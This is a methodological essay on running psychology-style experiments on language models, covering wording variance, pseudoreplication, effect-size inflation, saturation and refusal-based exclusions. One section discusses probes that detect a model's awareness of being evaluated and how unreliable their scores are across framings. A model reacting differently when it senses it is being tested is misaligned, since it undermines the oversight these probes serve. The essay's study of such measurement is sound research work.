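*Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (Wells and Windschitl, 1999) describes how this problem once confused research on child witnesses. Psychologists filmed a child or an adult giving the same scripted testimony, then asked people how credible the witness was. Each experiment used only one or two witnesses per age group, and the results conflicted. Some experiments found children less credible than adults, some found no difference, and some found children aged six to eight more credible.

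Wells, Turtle and Luus then collected ratings of 42 witnesses: 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults. Credibility varied much more within each age group than between groups. A randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult, so the earlier results had depended largely on which people the researchers happened to film. Wells and Windschitl say that an experiment with one witness per group has a functional sample size of one, however many people rate the witnesses.

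More raters can even make matters worse. Suppose adults are more credible on average, but the two groups overlap by half. If a researcher picks one witness at random from each group, the child will be more credible than the adult about 11% of the time, or 23% of the time if the overlap is 71%. When that happens, a few raters might not reveal the difference between the two witnesses, but a thousand will make it highly significant in the wrong direction. A second witness per group helps only a little. Even if the age groups do not differ, both children will outrank both adults, or the reverse, in one experiment out of three.

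Wells and Windschitl also showed how easily researchers miss the problem. They asked psychologists to evaluate an invented study in which 88% of people gave directions to a man and 57% gave them to a woman. When the description named the man and woman as Frank Miller and Judy Tendore, 63% of the faculty members objected that the study needed more men and women. When it called them "the male accomplice" and "the female accomplice", fewer than 15% did. Experimenters can check their own drafts by replacing the name of a condition with the wording they used. It is easier to see that a study needs more wordings when the draft says "The sentence 'An auditor will review your answers' made the model more candid" than when it says "Accountability made the model more candid".

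Statisticians call a factor fixed if the conclusions cover only the texts, people or questions in the experiment, and random if these stand for a larger set. Psychologists have usually treated people as random and texts as fixed, as the blog post *Stimuli as fixed effect fallacy* (2012) explains in response to an article by Judd, Westfall and Kenny. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark drew wide attention to this error, which he called the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments with linguistic materials and found that tests which allow for variation only among people, or only among items, can produce false positives at least ten times as often as intended.

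Using only one wording can also mislead a whole field. For years, psychologists studied the risky shift, a tendency of groups to make riskier decisions than individuals. According to *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli*, almost all of that research used a single set of materials, which later turned out to be highly unrepresentative.

Relying on one wording is riskiest for the text that differs between arms. A question that appears in every arm cannot create a difference by itself, although another question might show a larger or smaller effect. The audit sentence appears in only one arm, so the results cannot separate an effect of its particular wording from an effect of the audit.

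### Repeated answers are not participants

Counting a model's repeated answers as separate participants is pseudoreplication. To avoid it, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* separates three units. The unit of observation is a single response. The experimental unit is the smallest thing the researcher samples or manipulates independently. In a study that varies the prompts given to one model, this is the prompt condition. The unit of analysis is the level at which the researcher draws a conclusion. An experiment with one audit sentence and one placebo sentence therefore has only one experimental unit per arm, however many answers the model gives.

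The simplest remedy is to average the answers to each wording and analyse the averages. With equal numbers of answers per wording, this gives the same result as a multilevel model that treats answers, wordings and arms as separate levels. Multilevel models need about 20 clusters for stable estimates, and the workflow recommends treating results from fewer than five language models as descriptive. Results from only a few wordings call for similar caution.

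### Where the uncertainty comes from

Suppose an experimenter independently writes m audit sentences and m placebo sentences, combines each with the same q questions, and samples r answers to every combination. The estimated effect is the share of "unsure" answers in the audit arm minus the share in the placebo arm. Its variance, which is the square of its standard error, is approximately

variance = 2σ_w²/m + σ_d²/q + 2σ_e²/(mqr)

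The first term comes from differences in wording. Some audit sentences produce more "unsure" answers than others, and σ_w is the standard deviation of the share of "unsure" answers across sentences that express the same condition. Averaging over m sentences divides the variance by m, and the factor of 2 appears because each arm has its own sentences.

The second term comes from the questions. A hard question produces more "unsure" answers in both arms, so its difficulty cancels out in the difference between them. But the audit may affect some questions more than others, and σ_d is the standard deviation of that effect across questions.

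The third term is sampling noise. If an answer is yes with probability p and no otherwise, σ_e² is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. Each arm has mqr answers.

Suppose σ_w is 5 percentage points and σ_d is 10 points. There are 100 questions, and the model answers "unsure" about half the time, so σ_e is 50 points. The variance terms below are in squared percentage points.

| Wordings per arm | Repeats | Answers per arm | Wording term | Question term | Noise term | Standard error |
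|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 50 | 1 | 5 | 7.5 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 50 | 1 | 0.05 | 7.1 points |
| 10 | 1 | 1,000 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3.3 points |
| 10 | 10 | 10,000 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 points |

Collecting a hundred times as many answers to the same two sentences barely reduces the standard error, because r does not appear in the first term. Spreading the original 1,000 answers over ten sentences cuts the standard error by more than half.

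An experimenter who calculates the standard error from the noise term alone will also be badly overconfident. In the first row, they would get a standard error of √5, or 2.2 points, and call any difference above 4.4 points significant. If audits had no effect, 56% of experiments would still show a difference that large. In the second row, the threshold would drop to 0.4 points and the false-alarm rate would rise to 95%.

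The formula omits the interaction between wording and question. One audit sentence may lower the model's confidence on medical questions and another on history questions, even if both have the same average effect. If σ_wq is the standard deviation of this interaction, the interaction adds 2σ_wq²/(mq) to the variance. With a σ_wq of 15 points, the variance in the first row of the table rises by 4.5, almost as much as sampling noise contributes. More questions or wordings shrink this term, but more repeats do not.

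General prompt sensitivity may be mostly this interaction, because opposite shifts on different questions nearly cancel in the average. We therefore can't infer σ_w from a high flip rate after paraphrasing.

The first term also depends on how the experimenter writes the sentences. If they come in matched pairs, such as "An auditor will read this" and "A translator will read this", the shared frame's contribution cancels, and the first term becomes the variance of the within-pair differences, divided by m. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) covers designs of this kind more generally.

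### Thirty-six ways to announce a test

The effect of wording varies between measurements, and in one case it outweighed everything else. Noël (2026) examined probes for evaluation awareness in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*. Researchers build these probes by recording a model's internal activity on prompts that announce an evaluation and on prompts that suggest ordinary use. The difference between the average activity on each set gives a direction, and the model's score is how well other prompts separate along it. Two earlier studies compared these scores across models, and one found that they rose with model size while the other found that they fell.

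Noël wrote six wordings that announce an evaluation and six that suggest ordinary use, making 36 pairs, and put identical task text inside each. For every pair, Noël correlated the scores of four Qwen models with the logarithm of their size, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The correlations ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative. For one announcement, changing only the ordinary-use wording moved the correlation from +0.94 to −0.82.

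That wide range is weak evidence that framing matters. With four data points and no true relation, every correlation between −1 and +1 is about equally likely, so 36 random results would cover nearly the same range. The repeatability of the slopes is better evidence. When Noël split the scoring prompts into two halves, pairs of framings that gave a steep slope in one half tended to do so in the other, with a reliability of 0.87. The differences between framings were not just noise from the choice of scoring prompts. Both earlier results lie within the range, but the two studies also used different models, so framing may not explain their disagreement.

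To find out how much each choice contributed, Noël used generalizability theory, which psychologists developed in the 1970s for scores that depend on how they are measured. It divides the variance in scores among the object of measurement (here the model), the facets of the measurement (here the framings and the scoring prompts, or items), and their interactions. The model accounted for 0.8% of the variance. Most of the rest came from interactions between model and framing, meaning that the models' ranking changed with the framing.

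The theory summarises this in a coefficient between 0 and 1, which shows how reliably a design would rank the models:

Eρ² = σ_m² / [σ_m² + σ_mw²/k + σ_mi²/n + σ_res²/(kn)]

Here σ_m² is the variance between models, σ_mw² is the variance from the interaction of model and framing, σ_mi² is the variance from the interaction of model and items, and σ_res² is the residual variance. The design uses k framings and n blocks of items. Shifts that affect all models equally do not appear, because they leave the ranking unchanged. As in the variance formula, each source of error shrinks only when the researcher samples more of that source.

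With one framing and one block of items, the coefficient was 0.018. An unlimited number of items would raise it to only 0.021, while an unlimited number of framings would raise it to 0.541, because the directions varied much more with the framing than with the items. Two directions from the same framings but different items were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). Directions from different framings had an average similarity of 0.37.

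The 0.8% share is specific to this comparison. Four models from one family may not differ much, in which case they would account for little of the variance even with a good instrument. Averaged over all framings, their scores differed by only 0.023, compared with 0.102 in the published results. When Noël repeated the experiment on two other model families, the coefficient ranged from 0.012 to 0.263 across the three families, still far below the conventional standard of 0.80. The scores also measure the models' internal activity, so the experiment does not show that framing affects their behaviour to the same extent.

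Like wording, scoring software can be a hidden facet. Noël wrote 12 versions of the scoring software that were all consistent with the published description but differed in details such as how they handled line breaks. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component.

### A test that counts wordings

The false alarms that Helm and Priebe found when they compared two sets of sneaker paraphrases have a similar cause. One of the standard tests they used, the sign test, counts how many simulated shoppers prefer each set and checks whether the split is more lopsided than would be expected from coin tosses. But the shoppers are all one model with different instructions, so if one set happens to contain phrases the model tends to choose, most of the shoppers will prefer that set.

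Adding shoppers therefore made the sign test worse, as adding raters who watch the same two witnesses would. With five paraphrases per set and five repeats, the test raised false alarms in at most 32% of runs when there were ten shoppers. When there were 50, it did so in 35% to 71% of runs for nine of the ten models, and the tenth model always answered yes.

Helm and Priebe propose a permutation test that treats the wordings as the sample. It works as follows for two messages, A and B, each with m wordings:

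1. Pair each wording of A with a wording of B. For each pair, average the yes answers over all shoppers and repeats, and subtract B's average from A's.
2. Average the m differences. This is the observed effect.
3. Give each difference a random plus or minus sign and average them again. If the messages have the same effect, each difference was as likely to be negative as positive, so all patterns of signs are equally likely.
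4. Repeat the third step many times. The p-value is the share of patterns whose average is at least as far from zero as the observed effect.

Suppose five pairs of audit and placebo sentences give differences of 6, 4, 9, 2 and 5 points, an average of 5.2. Five differences have 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns of signs. Only the observed pattern and its reverse give an average at least as far from zero as 5.2, so the p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. Five pairs cannot give a smaller p-value, however large the differences are and however many answers are used to calculate each one.

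A test at the 5% level therefore needs at least six pairs, which give a minimum p-value of 2/64, or 0.031. Even then, the differences must nearly always agree in sign. If the sixth pair gave −1, four of the 64 patterns would be at least as extreme as the observed one, and the p-value would be 0.0625 again. A test at the 1% level needs at least eight pairs.

This contradicts one of the paper's theorems, which states that for any fixed number of wordings, the test's power (its chance of detecting a real effect) approaches 100% as the number of shoppers grows. With one wording per message, there are only two patterns, both equally far from zero, so the p-value is always 1. With two to five wordings, the p-value is always above 0.05. The proof assumes that the cutoff for significance lies below the observed effect. But with five wordings or fewer, the two unanimous patterns make up more than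 5% of all patterns, so the cutoff is as large as the effect.

The theorem has another weakness that adding more wordings does not fix. In the paper's equations, the wordings of A and B share the same random shifts, which cancel when we take the difference between A and B. The two sets of sneaker paraphrases consisted of different sentences, and their shifts did not cancel. If they had, the sign test would not have raised so many false alarms. When the shifts differ, the wording term remains no matter how many shoppers there are. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* makes the same point about experiments on people, where power typically does not approach 100% as the number of participants grows.

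The paper also reports power of up to 67% with five wordings when the shoppers compared sneakers with boots, although an exact test with so few wordings would never find a significant difference. The published procedure draws its sign patterns at random, so an estimated p-value can fall below 0.05 by chance, but this is rare with many draws. The software may instead have counted only patterns more extreme than the observed one, leaving out ties. Such a test would raise false alarms in 2 of 32 cases, or 6.25%, which is roughly compatible with the 2% to 7% that Helm and Priebe found with 50 shoppers.

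Their comparison of budgets still supports the variance formula. For Mistral's 14-billion-parameter model with 50 shoppers and five wordings, power was 49% with either five or 20 repeats. With 20 wordings and five repeats, it was 100%. Part of that increase may reflect how coarse the test is with five wordings, but the finding that extra repeats didn't help does not depend on this.

If the sentences in the two arms have no natural pairs, an experimenter can shuffle the arm labels instead. Ten sentences can be split into two groups of five in 252 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/252, or 0.8%. With four sentences per arm, it is 2.9%. A significant result shows that the two sets of sentences differ by more than chance, but four sentences per arm still give only a rough estimate of the average effect.

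### Writing the variants

More variants help only if they differ in features that might themselves affect the model's answers. If all ten audit sentences contain the word "auditor", averaging over them cannot show whether the model reacts to that word or to the prospect of a check. In a better set, some sentences would instead mention an inspector, a second team or a supervisor who reads a sample of the answers. The sentences would also vary in length, tone and position in the prompt, and share only the message that someone will check.

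Simonsohn (2025), in the post *Stimulus Plots*, argues that the main purpose of using several texts should be to make sure that they work for the reason the researcher has in mind, and considers five to ten texts enough in many situations. Earlier methodologists recommended dozens or hundreds so that the average would hold for texts nobody had tested. *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined* (2025), the article behind the post, proposes a procedure called Mix-and-Match, in which researchers divide the possible texts into categories and sample from each in a documented way. For audit sentences, the categories could be who checks, when they check and how formal the sentence is.

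Simonsohn also recommends plotting each text's effect next to the spread that chance alone would produce, which can reveal differences that an average would hide. One reanalysed experiment asked whether it is more acceptable to reveal someone's secret misdeed if the person acted intentionally. On average it was, but only 11 of 20 stories showed a significant effect. The largest effect came from a story about a man who cut himself, either on purpose because of emotional pain or by accident while chopping vegetables. Simonsohn suspects that people wanted to get him help, which has little to do with punishing intentional misdeeds.

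The two positions suit different purposes. Seven very different audit sentences that all raise the share of "unsure" answers are good evidence that the effect is not a quirk of one phrase, and better evidence than fifty near-copies. Estimating the size of the typical effect takes more sentences, and the number depends on σ_w, which an experimenter can gauge from a pilot study. Monin and Oppenheimer regard four texts as too few to treat as a random sample. They also point out that researchers have an unhelpful incentive to test only one story, because those who test four may have to explain to reviewers why the effect was stronger in some than in others.

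Someone also has to decide whether the variants express the same condition. Helm and Priebe had a small Mistral model both write and check the 50 remarks about sneakers. The list includes "running shoes", "comfortable athletic shoes" and a request to be shown some sneakers. A shopper could reasonably answer these differently. The list also includes "I'm considering buying sneakers" and "I'm considering buying a pair of sneakers", which probably shift the answers similarly and so count for less than two independent wordings.

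People who don't know the hypothesis make better judges. The experimenter can ask them to write down what a reader would learn from each sentence, without showing them any results. The experimenter can also include a few sentences that the judges should reject, such as one that threatens a penalty for mistakes, to check whether they are paying attention. Judges should accept audit sentences that differ in style but reject any that add a new reason for caution.

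### What the variants represent

In the 1950s, the psychologist Egon Brunswik complained that his colleagues applied a "double standard", according to an essay from the Brunswik Society (2022). They sampled people with great care, then generalised to new situations without having sampled any. Sampling prompts raises the question of what population they come from. An audit sentence could represent the instructions that companies actually put in their system prompts, or every sentence that a competent reader would understand as announcing a check. The average effect and σ_w may differ between these two populations.

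Wells and Windschitl concede that researchers often cannot define such a population, let alone sample it at random. They still recommend using several texts, since researchers seldom sample people at random either. But the standard error then applies only to texts like those in the experiment. If one language model writes all the variants, the results apply to that model's paraphrases. A trait that all of them share, such as excessive politeness, does not add to σ_w, so the standard error will be too small for any broader claim.

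Using several writers reduces this risk and lets the experimenter measure it. If ten people write three audit sentences each, the experimenter can check whether sentences by the same person have similar effects. If they do, the design has closer to ten independent wordings than thirty, and the analysis should first average the effects of each writer's sentences.

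## How effect sizes mislead

Even with a suitable placebo and enough wordings, an experimenter has to summarize thousands of answers in a few numbers. Some summary statistics that work well for people are unreliable when the respondent is a language model.

### Dividing by a very small spread

Cohen's d divides the difference between two arms by the standard deviation of the answers. That standard deviation mostly reflects differences between people in a survey, but only the random draw of tokens in repeated samples from one prompt. Suppose a model rating its confidence from 0 to 100 answers 70 in 90% of control runs and 72 in the rest, and adding the audit sentence reverses these shares. The mean rises from 70.2 to 71.8, the standard deviation in each arm is 0.6, and d is 1.6/0.6, or 2.7. Among people whose answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the same rise would give a d of 0.06.

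When nearly all answers are identical, a few stray ones determine d. If 1,000 control answers are all 4 except two 5s, and 1,000 treatment answers are all 5 except two 4s, d is about 22. With one stray answer in each arm, d would be about 32, and with none it would be undefined, because the formula divides by zero.

Experiments on language models can produce much larger effect sizes than the same experiments on people. In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) ran 14 experiments from Many Labs 2 on four models at several temperatures. At the two lowest temperatures, 12 effect sizes exceeded 4, and the largest was 21.6. No effect size in the human data, including the original studies, exceeded 2.

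Most effects shrank as the temperature rose, because the program divides the log-odds by the temperature before drawing an answer. Suppose the log-odds of "yes" are −1 in the control arm and +1 in the treatment arm. At temperature 1, the shares of "yes" answers are 27% and 73%, which gives a d of 1.0. At 0.5, the shares are 12% and 88%, and d is 2.4. At 0.1, there would probably be no variation within either arm, even with a thousand answers in each. The prompts and the model are the same at every temperature, so d partly depends on a software setting.

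Some models' answers vary very little even at ordinary settings. *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) could not analyse six of 14 experiments because GPT-3.5 gave the same or nearly the same answer every time. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) had GPT-4o answer opinion questions as various Americans at temperature 1, with 50 answers for each combination of person and question. All 50 were identical for 57% of the combinations.

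Training seems to be part of the cause. Jang and colleagues asked successive versions of the open model OLMo-2 to draw answers with stated probabilities, and the error grew at every stage of training after the first. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models pick numbers, also found that answers varied less after instruction tuning in every pair of models it measured.

Effects also tend to be larger in models than in people. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, reran 156 published human experiments on three models. Measured as Fisher's z, a transformed correlation, the models' effects were two to three times as large as the human ones. When the original study had found no significant effect, the models produced a significant one in 68% to 83% of cases. Cui and colleagues point out that some of these effects could also exist in people but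 be too small to detect in the noisier human data.

The problem persists in newer models. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, compared simulated and human values of d for 25 effects. The average error was 1.25 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 1.96 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.90 for GPT-6 Sol, although all three got the direction of the effect right about 80% of the time. With only 25 effects, a few extreme values could account for much of these averages, since a single d of 80 adds about 3.2 to the average. In one experiment, all three models produced a pair of conditions with no variance. Chiron, which Ye and colleagues trained to reproduce the spread of human answers, had an average error of 0.22.

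Models do not always exaggerate effects. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) gave three models descriptions of 522 people who had rated the accuracy of news headlines, some with an AI-generated credibility label and some without. The label explained 0.3% of the variance in people's ratings (partial eta squared), 0.2% in GPT-5.2's, 0.1% in Gemma's and 16.8% in a small Llama model's. The models ran at temperature 0, so their ratings varied because the prompts contained different people and headlines, not because of random sampling.

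A large d can come from a large shift or a small spread. Experimenters can distinguish the two by reporting the shift in scale points and the standard deviation of each arm. When comparing a model with people, it makes sense to divide both shifts by the human standard deviation.

### Saturation

Near-certain answers can also hide an effect, and the usual technical checks do not detect such saturation.

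Kang set three checks before running the experiment on question order. Each answer label had to be a single token, tokens other than the labels had to have less than 1% of the probability, and the probabilities had to match the shares in sampled conversations. The model passed all three, but its answers were saturated for 17 of 18 question pairs, and for 7 of 8 when it played a survey respondent in the year of the original poll. Passing the checks shows that the experimenter has read the probabilities correctly, but those probabilities can still be too close to 0 or 1 to show an effect.

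Kang counted a pair as saturated if the more likely answer had a probability above 0.99 in more than half of the measured positions. Lowering the probability threshold to 0.95 raised the count from 17 of the 18 pairs to all 18, so the exact threshold made little difference.

A saturated model can still be very sensitive to its prompt. Some of Kang's results changed drastically when a model played a respondent, but on the eight pairs tested with and without that role, the share of saturated positions only rose from 78% to 79%. A saturated model tends to either not react or reverse its answer completely, and neither result measures how strong the influence was.

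Drawing more samples rarely helps to detect a treatment's effect. In some of Jang and colleagues' tests, the log-odds between GPT-4o's two most likely answers exceeded 14. At 14, the second answer appears about once in 1.2 million draws. A treatment that raised its log-odds by 1, a substantial effect when two answers are closer to equally likely, would make it appear about once in 440,000. Raising the temperature doesn't help much either. Turning a gap of 14 into a 70/30 split would take a temperature near 17, and the provider's maximum is 2.

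Experimenters should check for saturation before interpreting the results, preferably in a pilot that uses only the control prompt. They might keep questions that the model answers yes to between 20% and 80% of the time and replace the others with questions that offer closer choices. The experiment then needs new answers, because reusing the pilot answers can create a false effect. Suppose the model answers yes to a question 90% of the time, but only 15 of its 20 pilot answers happen to be yes. The question passes the screen at 75%. If those 20 answers also served as the control arm, a treatment that left the rate at 90% would appear to raise it by 15 points. Screening also limits the conclusion to questions on which the model gives mixed answers under the control prompt.

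Jang and colleagues randomly varied the order of the options and the phrasing of the question, which brought GPT-4o's answers closer to those of the American public, reducing the error by 21%. But the added variety in answers comes from general prompt sensitivity, so the more human-looking distribution doesn't show that the model has graded opinions.

### The same shift from different starting points

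Two models that react equally strongly can seem to differ, because the same shift in log-odds changes a percentage less when it is near 0% or 100%. If the audit sentence raised the log-odds of admitting uncertainty by 0.8 in two models, a model that admits it 50% of the time would rise to 69%, while one that admits it 95% of the time would rise to about 98%.

| | Without audit sentence | With audit sentence | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
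|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 69.0% | 19.0 | 0.8 |
| Model B | 95% | 97.7% | 2.7 | 0.8 |

In percentage points, Model A looks seven times as sensitive. If the rows were two prompt formats instead of two models, the same numbers would look like an interaction between the audit and the format. It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake and treat equal changes in percentage points as equal effects. Rises from 50% to 54% and from 95% to 99% are both 4 points, but the first is 0.16 in log-odds and the second is 1.65.

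The right scale depends on the question. A company that wants to know how many more users will see an admission of uncertainty needs percentage points. A researcher who wants to know whether two models react equally strongly to the audit has more reason to use log-odds, though influences may not add up on that scale either. If an interaction appears on only one of the two scales, it is safest to report both results and claim little. No change of scale can remove an interaction in which the audit sentence raises the share in one format and lowers it in the other.

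Ratings have floors and ceilings too. In a case study by Ye and colleagues, a Qwen model read notes about a person and predicted how much that person would enjoy maintaining employee records, from 1 to 5. The researchers replaced three disorganised habits in the notes with organised ones, one at a time. The predicted rating went from 1.12 to 1.11, 1.25 and then 4.96. Chiron's predictions rose steadily, from 2.26 to 2.87, 3.57 and 4.35. On their own, the Qwen ratings could equally mean that organised habits matter only in combination, or that their effects added up all along but didn't show until the total crossed a threshold.

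Log-odds can also mislead, because estimates from counts become very noisy when nearly all the answers are the same. Going from 998 to 999 yeses in 1,000 answers raises the log-odds from 6.2 to 6.9, while going from 500 to 501 raises them by only 0.004.

Averaging across questions before calculating the shift in log-odds can also mislead. Suppose Model C answers yes to one question 5% of the time and to another 95% of the time, and a treatment raises the log-odds by 1 on both. The shares become 12.5% and 98.1%, so the average rises from 50% to 55.3%, an increase of only 0.21 in log-odds. Model D starts at 50% on both questions, and the same treatment raises its average to 73.1%, an increase of 1.0 in log-odds. The effect would seem almost five times as large for Model D, although the treatment shifted the log-odds equally on every question for both models. Calculating the shift for each question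 and then averaging the shifts avoids this problem.

### Opposite effects that cancel

Kang's results for single questions show that an average near zero can result from large changes in opposite directions. Across all 36 questions in the 18 pairs, asking a question second instead of first lowered the probability of the first answer option (or of "yes") by an average of 4 percentage points. The average size of the change, regardless of direction, was 29 points. In one pair, the probability fell by 39 points for one question and rose by 39 for the other.

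Kang read the probabilities directly, so sampling noise did not cause those changes. An experimenter who has only counts of answers must first work out how much each question's result would vary by chance. With ten answers to each version and shares near 50%, the difference for one question has a standard error of √(2 × 0.25/10), or 22 points. Dozens of questions would then show "effects" of 30 or 40 points even if the treatment did nothing.

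Running the whole experiment a second time with the same questions separates real differences between questions from chance ones, because only the real differences recur. Suppose the effects on single questions have a standard deviation of 25 points in each run, and the correlation between the runs is 0.20. The covariance, 0.20 × 25² = 125, estimates the variance of the true effects. Their standard deviation is therefore about 11 points, less than half the 25 observed in each run. The largest effects in a single run are mostly noise, and if the average effect is zero, a question with an effect of +40 in the first run should show about +8 in the second.

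An exact repetition shows only that the effects recur for those prompts. Kang's pair with the opposite 39-point effects would have given the same results however many times it was repeated. But when Kang swapped the letters that stood for the answers, the combined size of the two order effects fell from 136 points to 19. In another pair, the imbalance that should be zero under the QQ equality was −0.56 with one labelling and +0.92 with the other, and pooling them gave only +0.18. The second run should therefore use different layouts and a different audit sentence, so that any effect that recurs can be attributed to the audit and the question.

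Even then, an irrelevant sentence may also push some questions up and others down. The experimenter can run the placebo twice too, and compare the spread of its true effects with the spread for the audit. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 11 points for the audit and 10 for a placebo sentence about a translator, most of the variation is general prompt sensitivity.

### Dropping answers after the treatment

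Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but discarding answers afterwards can undo this. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, show this with a survey experiment about Allison Eid, then a judge on the Colorado Supreme Court. All participants read a short biography of her, and a randomly chosen subset also read that Donald Trump had named her as a possible nominee to the US Supreme Court. Among everyone who answered, reading this extra information lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.214 points on a four-point scale.

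Participants then rated how liberal or conservative Eid was. The mention of Trump seemed to raise support by 0.257 among those who rated her close to their own position and to lower it by 0.460 among the others. Both results were highly significant, and both were biased. The mention of Trump made Eid seem more conservative, so the people who rated her close to their own position were more conservative in the treatment group than in the control group. The comparison therefore mixed the effect of the treatment with this difference in politics.

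Montgomery and colleagues reviewed 75 articles with experiments, published in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014. In 35 of them, researchers had selected participants based on, or controlled for, something the treatment could have changed. They often did so with good intentions, for example to remove people who had failed an attention check.

In experiments on language models, the responses usually considered for exclusion are refusals, answers in an invalid format and transcripts that mention a test. Suppose an experimenter asks 500 hard and 500 easy questions, and the model answers "unsure" to 70% of the hard ones and 10% of the easy ones, or 40% overall. Adding a sentence about an audit to the prompt makes the model refuse 200 of the hard questions but doesn't change its other answers. Of the 800 remaining answers, 260 are "unsure" (210 hard and 50 easy), which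 is 32.5%. If the experimenter dropped the refusals, the audit sentence would appear to have lowered admissions of uncertainty by 7.5 points.

Extreme-value bounds, one of the remedies that Montgomery and colleagues discuss, show how much depends on the missing answers. If all 200 would have been "unsure", the "unsure" share with the audit sentence is 46%. If none would have been, it is 26%. The effect could then lie anywhere between −14 and +6 points, because the experiment can show little about the answers the model withheld. It is often better to treat refusal as a separate result and report the shares of "unsure", "sure" and "refused" in each arm.

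Language models allow another remedy, because both arms contain the same questions. If the model always refuses those 200 questions after the audit sentence and never refuses the others, the experimenter can drop the 200 from both arms. The control share among the remaining 800 is also 32.5%, so the false effect disappears. The result applies only to questions the model answers in both conditions. If the model refuses a question in only some runs, the method no longer fully works, because the refused runs may be the ones that would have ended in "unsure".

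An effect size can mislead even when both arms have the same refusal rate, because the treatment may change which questions the model refuses. A small number of refusals can also matter. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 98 of the 4,277 requests in Ye and colleagues' simulated experiments, and the analysis left these out. The experiments had 45 conditions, with an average of 95 simulated participants each. The refusals would hardly matter if they were spread evenly, but if they were concentrated in a few sensitive conditions, they could change the results there considerably.

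Discarding whole experiments can also make a method look better than it is. Saynova and colleagues tested whether models can predict which human findings will replicate, and they dropped an experiment if at least 20% of a model's answers were invalid. At a temperature of 1.5, only five of the 14 experiments remained for each of Qwen and Mistral. These two results had the highest F1 scores in the paper (0.80), but each leaves out the nine experiments where the model gave too many invalid answers.

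### Estimates that pass a significance filter

When an experiment has a large standard error, only an overestimate can be statistically significant. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin call the average overstatement the exaggeration ratio. Suppose the audit sentence has a true effect of 5 points, and the experimenter uses the designs from the wording calculation, with 100 questions and a correct standard error.

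| Design | Standard error | Chance of significance | Average size of significant estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wording per arm, 10 repeats | 7.5 points | 10% | 18 points |
| 10 wordings per arm, 1 repeat | 3.3 points | 33% | 8.7 points |
| 10 wordings per arm, 10 repeats | 2.5 points | 50% | 7.0 points |

In the first design, an estimate must exceed 14.7 points to count as significant, so every significant result is at least about three times the size of the true effect. About 4% of significant results also have the wrong sign.

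Ignoring the variation between wordings makes the error harder to notice. With one wording per arm and a standard error based on sampling noise alone, 64% of experiments would produce a significant estimate. These estimates would average 10 points, twice the true effect, and about one in six would have the wrong sign.

When journals publish significant results more readily than others, the human effects that researchers compare models with are too large, so a model that matches them may be exaggerating too. Chiron learned partly from published averages and effects and could have inherited such errors. But publication bias does not explain why models produce effects even larger than the published ones. *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4 on 70 preregistered American survey experiments with 469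 effects, including some not yet published. GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects but overestimated their size.

A shortage of null results also distorts models' scores. Ye and colleagues scored whether each model found significant effects where people had, using F1, which gives no credit for correctly finding no effect. Chiron had the lowest score, 0.68, although it correctly found no effect in 14 comparisons and the other models did so in only two to five. Based on the published counts, a program that called all 53 comparisons significant would have scored between 0.74 and 0.85.

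An experimenter can create the same filter in an afternoon by trying prompts until one works. If 20 audit sentences have no effect and the experimenter tests each separately at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one result is significant. The selected sentence's effect will shrink when the experimenter reruns it on new questions, so the paper should report that second estimate and the number of sentences tried.

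### Which quantities to report

| Outcome | Main result | Needed to interpret it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Share of yes in each arm and the difference in percentage points | Average shift in log-odds per question; share of saturated questions; refusals in each arm |
| Rating | Difference in means, in scale points | Share of answers at each point of the scale; standard deviation and entropy in each arm |
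| Open-ended | Share of answers with a feature defined beforehand | Accuracy of the coding in each arm; length of the answers; refusals in each arm |

The interval around each main result should reflect variation across wordings, questions and repeated answers. With enough questions, researchers should also report how much the effect varies between questions, corrected for noise, alongside the average.

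The standard deviation alone can fail to show that a model's ratings have collapsed onto a few options. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) describes a model that answered a five-point scale only with 1, 3 and 5, choosing 3 in 60% of cases. Its variance was similar to that in other conditions, but its entropy was 1.24 bits, compared with 2.20 for people. Entropy is 0 bits when all answers are the same and 2.32 when all five options are equally common. A model that never answers 4 cannot show a small shift from 3 to 4, so an unchanged mean is weak evidence that the context had no effect.

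A person or another model has to code open-ended answers, and coding errors usually shrink an effect. Suppose the coder recognises 80% of real admissions of uncertainty and wrongly flags 10% of the other answers. A true rise from 40% to 50% then appears as 38% to 45%. If the error rates differ between arms, they can also create an apparent effect where none exists. Coders should therefore not know which arm an answer came from, which may require removing phrases such as "since an auditor will read this" from the answers.

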